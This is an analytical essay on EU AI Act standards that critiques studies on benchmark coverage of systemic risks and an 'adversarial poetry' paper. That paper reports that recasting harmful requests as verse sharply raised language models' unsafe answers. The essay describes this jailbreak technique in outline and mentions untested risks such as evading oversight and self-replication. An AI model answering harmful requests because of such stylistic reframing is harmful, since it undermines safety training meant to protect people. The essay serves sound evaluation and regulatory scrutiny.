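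A log of everything that goes into a triage tool is a collection of medical records, and making it tamper-proof may also make it harder to delete. CEN's draft has a clause on log protection and privacy, and under the ISO draft, logs include user identities only where privacy permits. Bisconti and Galisai don't discuss the problem in the white paper, although in 2024 Bisconti had used privacy as his example of a conflict between requirements.

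### Borrowing from international standards

Bisconti and Galisai want European standards to take clauses from global ones wherever possible, to save work and keep companies from having to follow two sets of rules. They cite ISO/IEC 42001 for this, the AI management standard that the Commission had rejected for the Act's quality management duty, partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

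The JRC brief explains that international AI standards tend to protect organisations' objectives, while the Act protects people. If hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants and they never find out why, the employer's risk may be small because nobody is likely to sue, but the harm to the applicants is large. The European draft on risk management therefore excludes risks to organisations from its scope.

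This is a good objection to importing criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't apply to everything in international standards. A timestamp means the same thing whoever bears the risk, so an international logging standard can be useful here. Bisconti and Galisai allow for this difference when they say that European standards must be precise where EU law has no global counterpart, but they should have named risk as the main case.

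### Who gets to decide

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in a complaint to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public can't see whom the experts work for. It wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that industry has the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Representatives of small businesses lead the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and consumer and trade union organisations also take part.

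This weakens the charge of dominance but doesn't settle it. Counting experts doesn't measure their influence, and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the complaint wants disclosed. The Commission can't check this because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged the efforts at inclusiveness but found that important questions about transparency remained.

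Sectoral profiles would make those questions more pressing. Whoever writes the triage profile would decide how many urgent patients a tool may miss, which is partly a moral and political choice. Bisconti and Galisai recognise that tolerance for error depends on "societal expectations", but they don't explain how a committee should find out what those expectations are.

They also give only their university affiliation, so a reader would not learn from the white paper that Bisconti has helped to draft the standards he is defending, or that he co-founded DEXAI. His experience on the committee probably makes the paper better informed, but Corporate Europe Observatory wants experts to disclose ties like these.

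## Whether current AI tests can serve as evidence

An assurance case depends on the test results it cites. In two 2025 studies, Bisconti and his co-authors argued that the tests AI developers usually publish are weaker evidence than they look. Both studies are about general-purpose AI models, which fall under the Code of Practice and not the harmonised standards, so applying their findings to hiring software or a triage tool requires a further argument.

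### What six popular benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), on which Bisconti is the last of six authors, compares popular benchmarks with the Code of Practice. Under the Code, providers of the most advanced models are asked to assess "systemic risks", meaning severe threats to public health, safety or democracy across the EU. The paper turns the Code's list of what they should examine into 13 capabilities (what a model can do, such as find security holes in software) and nine propensities (what it tends to do, such as "hallucinate", or present false information as fact).

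The researchers checked which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report for their models. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions, too many to label by hand, so experts labelled 597 of them and three language models labelled the same 597. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then used Gemini to label the whole collection.

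A question can get several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table shows the two labels with the highest average share. Each figure is the percentage of a benchmark's questions with that label, calculated from the study's counts.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Hallucination | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 115,700 | 77% | 24% |
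| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 7% | 1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83% | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found hard | 6,511 | 36% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 74% | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 93% | 7% |
| Average of the six | | | 61.6% | 31.2% |

The average weights each benchmark equally, so that MMLU doesn't dominate it. Bias ranks third at 17.2%, and nearly all of that comes from BBQ.

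The questions hardly cover the most dangerous capabilities. The model found 31 questions on cyberattacks, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automating AI research. No question tested whether an AI system colludes or comes into conflict with others.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't show that a provider has assessed systemic risks properly. They want regulators to ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that also includes red-teaming and monitoring, and researchers to build new benchmarks around the Code's categories.

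### What the numbers can bear

The 61.6% figure is weak evidence of what benchmark designers care about. MMLU supplies most of the hallucination labels, because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a student who picks the wrong date for a battle has only made a mistake, and Prandi and colleagues admit that their method confuses ignorance with making things up. The same labels inflate their estimate that the benchmarks cover the risk of harmful manipulation at 88%. The study counts hallucination as part of manipulation, so a history question can count as a manipulation test.

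The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the benchmark's 2,500 questions as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, but a correct answer to a chemistry question doesn't show whether the model would help a poisoner. Gemini also gave the hallucination label to 1,852 questions and the reliability label to 1,855, so most likely it fell back on the same labels for hard questions. The paper instead praises the benchmark as the only one that meaningfully tests for harmful use.

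The authors argue that the zeros would remain even with a good deal of labelling error. They are probably right, but the 597 expert labels can't establish this. Questions that are almost absent from the whole collection will be almost absent from a small sample, so the check can't measure how well Gemini recognises them. A better reason to believe the zeros is that nobody would expect a multiple-choice exam to test whether a model hides its actions from its supervisors.

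That is also the main problem with the study. It looked for dangerous capabilities in question-and-answer benchmarks built for other purposes, and left out tests that come closer to measuring them. Its own list of benchmarks that developers report includes SecureBio, a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, and SWE-Bench, which tests software engineering. The researchers excluded coding tests as having little to do with safety, although a model that can't write software is unlikely to automate AI research, one of the capabilities that none of the benchmark questions covered.

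Developers also hire outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but say these tests are often confidential and so aren't part of the standard public evidence. Their complaint about secrecy is fair, but it doesn't support their suggestion that developers are "flying blind", and a regulator can ask to see a confidential report.

The modest version of the conclusion is correct. A provider that submitted only its scores on these six benchmarks would have shown almost nothing about loss of control. But that was clear without the 194,955 labels, and the study doesn't show how many providers would submit only those scores.

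### Starting from the risks

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting from the four systemic risks that the Code prioritises (the weapons listed above, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and looking for benchmarks that bear on each. They found 19 public benchmarks and took 1,188 items from them. So public tests related to loss of control exist, although Emmerson and colleagues say that coverage is uneven. Their website lets a reader go from a model's grade for each risk to the benchmarks behind it.

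They also reworded each request in ways meant to preserve its harm, then placed it in an invented workplace with documents and some pressure on the model. They ran all this on 18 models, most of them newer than the ones in Bisconti's studies.

Rewording alone had little effect, changing no model's average score by as much as four points out of 100. The workplace scenarios had larger effects, ranging from a 21-point drop to an 8-point rise. The gaps were largest when the researchers kept only the lowest score for each item, which put models 14 to 37 points below their averages.

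Those last figures should be read with care, because the lowest of several scores will be low even if wording makes no difference. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and its failures are random. Asked five versions of a request, it will answer all five safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Its worst-case score would be 31 points below its average by chance alone. A laboratory could measure how much of the gap is due to chance by also asking the identical question five times. A sectoral profile that judged systems by their worst run would need to require this.

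Some rewrites also changed the question. A reviewer compared a sample with the originals and judged that 83% tested the same harm, but only 67% of the rewrites about manipulation did.

Emmerson and colleagues say that their index doesn't measure legal compliance, though readers may miss this. In a survey of 21 users, nearly all said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. An auditor reading a grade could make the same mistake.

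### The poetry paper

Bisconti is first author of a November 2025 paper on "adversarial poetry" from Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza and DEXAI. The paper reports that language models from nine companies were, on average, much more likely to answer harmful requests written in verse than ones written in prose.

Bisconti and his co-authors argue that a good benchmark score can overstate how robust a model is, because fixed benchmarks assume that the model will behave much the same when the input changes a little. On a standard safety benchmark of 1,200 prompts, the 25 models tested gave unsafe answers to an average of 8% of the prompts in prose and 43% in verse. The researchers therefore want compliance checks to include changes of style and framing as well as benchmark scores.

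The inference is sound, and it doesn't depend on poetry. MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested its own altered prompts, and they raised the rate of unsafe answers from about 20% to 40%. But the plain rewording by Emmerson and colleagues barely changed the averages. The standard therefore has to specify which kinds of variation count, because if it only required varied inputs, a provider could choose variations it knows to be harmless.

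The paper is less convincing on the law. It warns against relying on benchmarks alone, but as Emmerson and colleagues point out, Article 55 of the AI Act already requires adversarial testing for models with systemic risk. A provider of such a model that submitted only benchmark scores would not meet this requirement, even if every score were accurate.

### Checking the paper

The paper's title calls the technique "universal", but "widespread" would be accurate. The text describes worse behaviour in all the models tested, yet the paper's results show that one of the 25 did slightly better when the benchmark was in verse. The average got worse for each of the nine companies, by between 3 and 62 percentage points.

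Another claim in the conclusion is that a change of style can cut refusals by an order of magnitude. On the benchmark, the average share of safe answers fell from 92% to 57%, which is bad but far less than a tenfold drop. The share of unsafe answers rose about fivefold on average.

Other problems in the January 2026 version concern the method:

- **No comparison for the hand-written set.** Besides the converted benchmark, the authors wrote 20 prompts themselves, and models answered 62% of these unsafely. They report no results for the same requests in prose, so nobody can tell how much of the 62% comes from the verse. The converted benchmark is much better evidence.
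- **Judges that were also contestants.** Three language models decided which answers were unsafe, and all three were among the 25 under test. A model that misses the harm in its own answer may miss it again as a judge. That would make the problem look smaller than it is, but the authors could have avoided the doubt by using other judges.
- **A wrong percentage.** The paper puts the share of outputs that people checked at 5%. They checked 600 of about 60,000, which is 1%.

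The last mistake is embarrassing but does limited damage. A random sample of 600 outputs can estimate an overall rate to within about four percentage points, but it is too small to check individual models because it includes an average of only 24 outputs from each.

The paper's limitations section acknowledges that the tests covered only single messages in English and Italian, used one procedure to convert the benchmark, and kept each company's default safety settings. It also says that full human labelling would probably change the absolute numbers. The paper argues that the true rates are probably higher than reported because it defined "unsafe" strictly, but it also cites research showing that language models acting as judges tend to call too many answers harmful. These effects would bias the reported rates in opposite directions, and the paper doesn't measure either, so calling the rates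 a "lower bound" is too confident.

In *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), a report by the German broadcaster DW, co-author Federico Pierucci said it was still unclear why verse had this effect. The group returned to the question in May 2026 with *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a study of one model with openly available weights. It found that no single poetic device explains the effect. Until someone finds the cause, auditors will have trouble predicting which other changes of style they need to test.

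### Companies, critics and DEXAI's interest

The paper got a lot of press, some of it inaccurate. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex in *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*, gave a figure of roughly 90% for the hand-written prompts, but the paper's average is 62%. Bertuzzi also reported the researchers' view that leading companies' safety features fall short of the AI Act. The experiment can't show this, because the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and one successful trick doesn't prove that a provider has failed to do so.

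The European Commission had not answered MLex when the article came out on 20 November 2025, and it had no power to enforce these rules until August 2026. According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025), Bisconti said that his team had contacted all the companies before publication and that only Anthropic replied, to say it was reviewing the findings. eWeek also reports that Meta declined to comment. Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, said the company was updating its filters to "look past the artistic nature of content".

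If those updates worked, some of the results are out of date. Most of the models tested in the paper date from 2025, and developers have released many since. Tests by Emmerson and colleagues suggest that newer models can still do much worse on some versions of a request than on others, but those tests didn't include verse, so they don't show whether this weakness remains.

The harshest criticism, that the paper was "an advert … shaped a bit like a paper", came from David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI. A commenter who passed it on under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* noted that most of the authors had ties to DEXAI, but wasn't sure that they were being as disingenuous as Gerard thought. Gerard also objected that every language model so far has been open to "jailbreaks", inputs that get around its safety training, so one more is nothing new. This is true,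 but it supports Bisconti's argument about benchmarks, because if many kinds of input can get around the safety training, a score based on one kind is even less informative.

Bertuzzi calls DEXAI "an AI safety evaluation company", and *Bench-2-CoP* lists it as an affiliation for four of its six authors, including Bisconti. Both studies conclude that companies need more evaluation, which benefits anyone who sells it. This conflict of interest makes independent replication more valuable, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the problems with the two studies would be just as serious without it.

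The authors made replication harder by withholding their prompts for safety reasons. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who runs the blog, thinks they should release the data. Publishing working attacks is obviously risky, however, and the authors could get most of the benefit by giving the prompts to an independent laboratory that agrees to keep them private. A standard will face the same problem, because a test that only its inventors can run is useless for conformity assessment.

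### From language models to high-risk systems

The poetry paper says its findings expose a gap in "conformity-assessment practices". But the authors tested only language models, without the filters and other software that a company might build around them, and did not test any high-risk systems. An auditor of a high-risk system has to test the complete product, which could be more or less safe than the model inside it.

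Much of the evidence doesn't carry over to a system such as a triage tool that reads symptoms and blood pressure. The models failed by answering requests they should have refused, and the triage tool gets no such requests. Its auditor doesn't need a benchmark for self-replication either. *Bench-2-CoP* identifies missing categories using a list written for general-purpose models.

The case is stronger for products that use a language model to read free text. Hiring software may have to rank applicants with the same qualifications who write very differently, perhaps because of their age, schooling or first language. An auditor could take 200 applications, have people rewrite each one in another style without changing the facts, and count how many applicants move on or off the shortlist. If 30 of them do, the software isn't robust, however accurate it was on the original applications. We can't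 predict the result from either of Bisconti's studies, but the poetry paper is a good reason to run the test. The white paper's definition of reproducibility requires this kind of check.

The method of *Bench-2-CoP* may be more useful here than its results. The drafters of the accuracy and robustness parts could list every requirement next to the tests that would provide evidence for it. Any requirement without a test would then be visible before companies have to comply. People should do the matching, which is practical for a few dozen clauses.

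The tests would also need fresh material. As Pierucci told DW, anyone can rewrite a text in endless ways, and a published list of rewrites would soon become another benchmark for developers to train on. A standard could instead fix the kinds of variation and have each laboratory draw new examples. Results would then differ between laboratories, but only slightly if the samples are large. If a system handles 90% of varied inputs correctly and two laboratories each test it on 1,000 independent examples of the same kind, their results should be within about three percentage points of each other 95% of the time.
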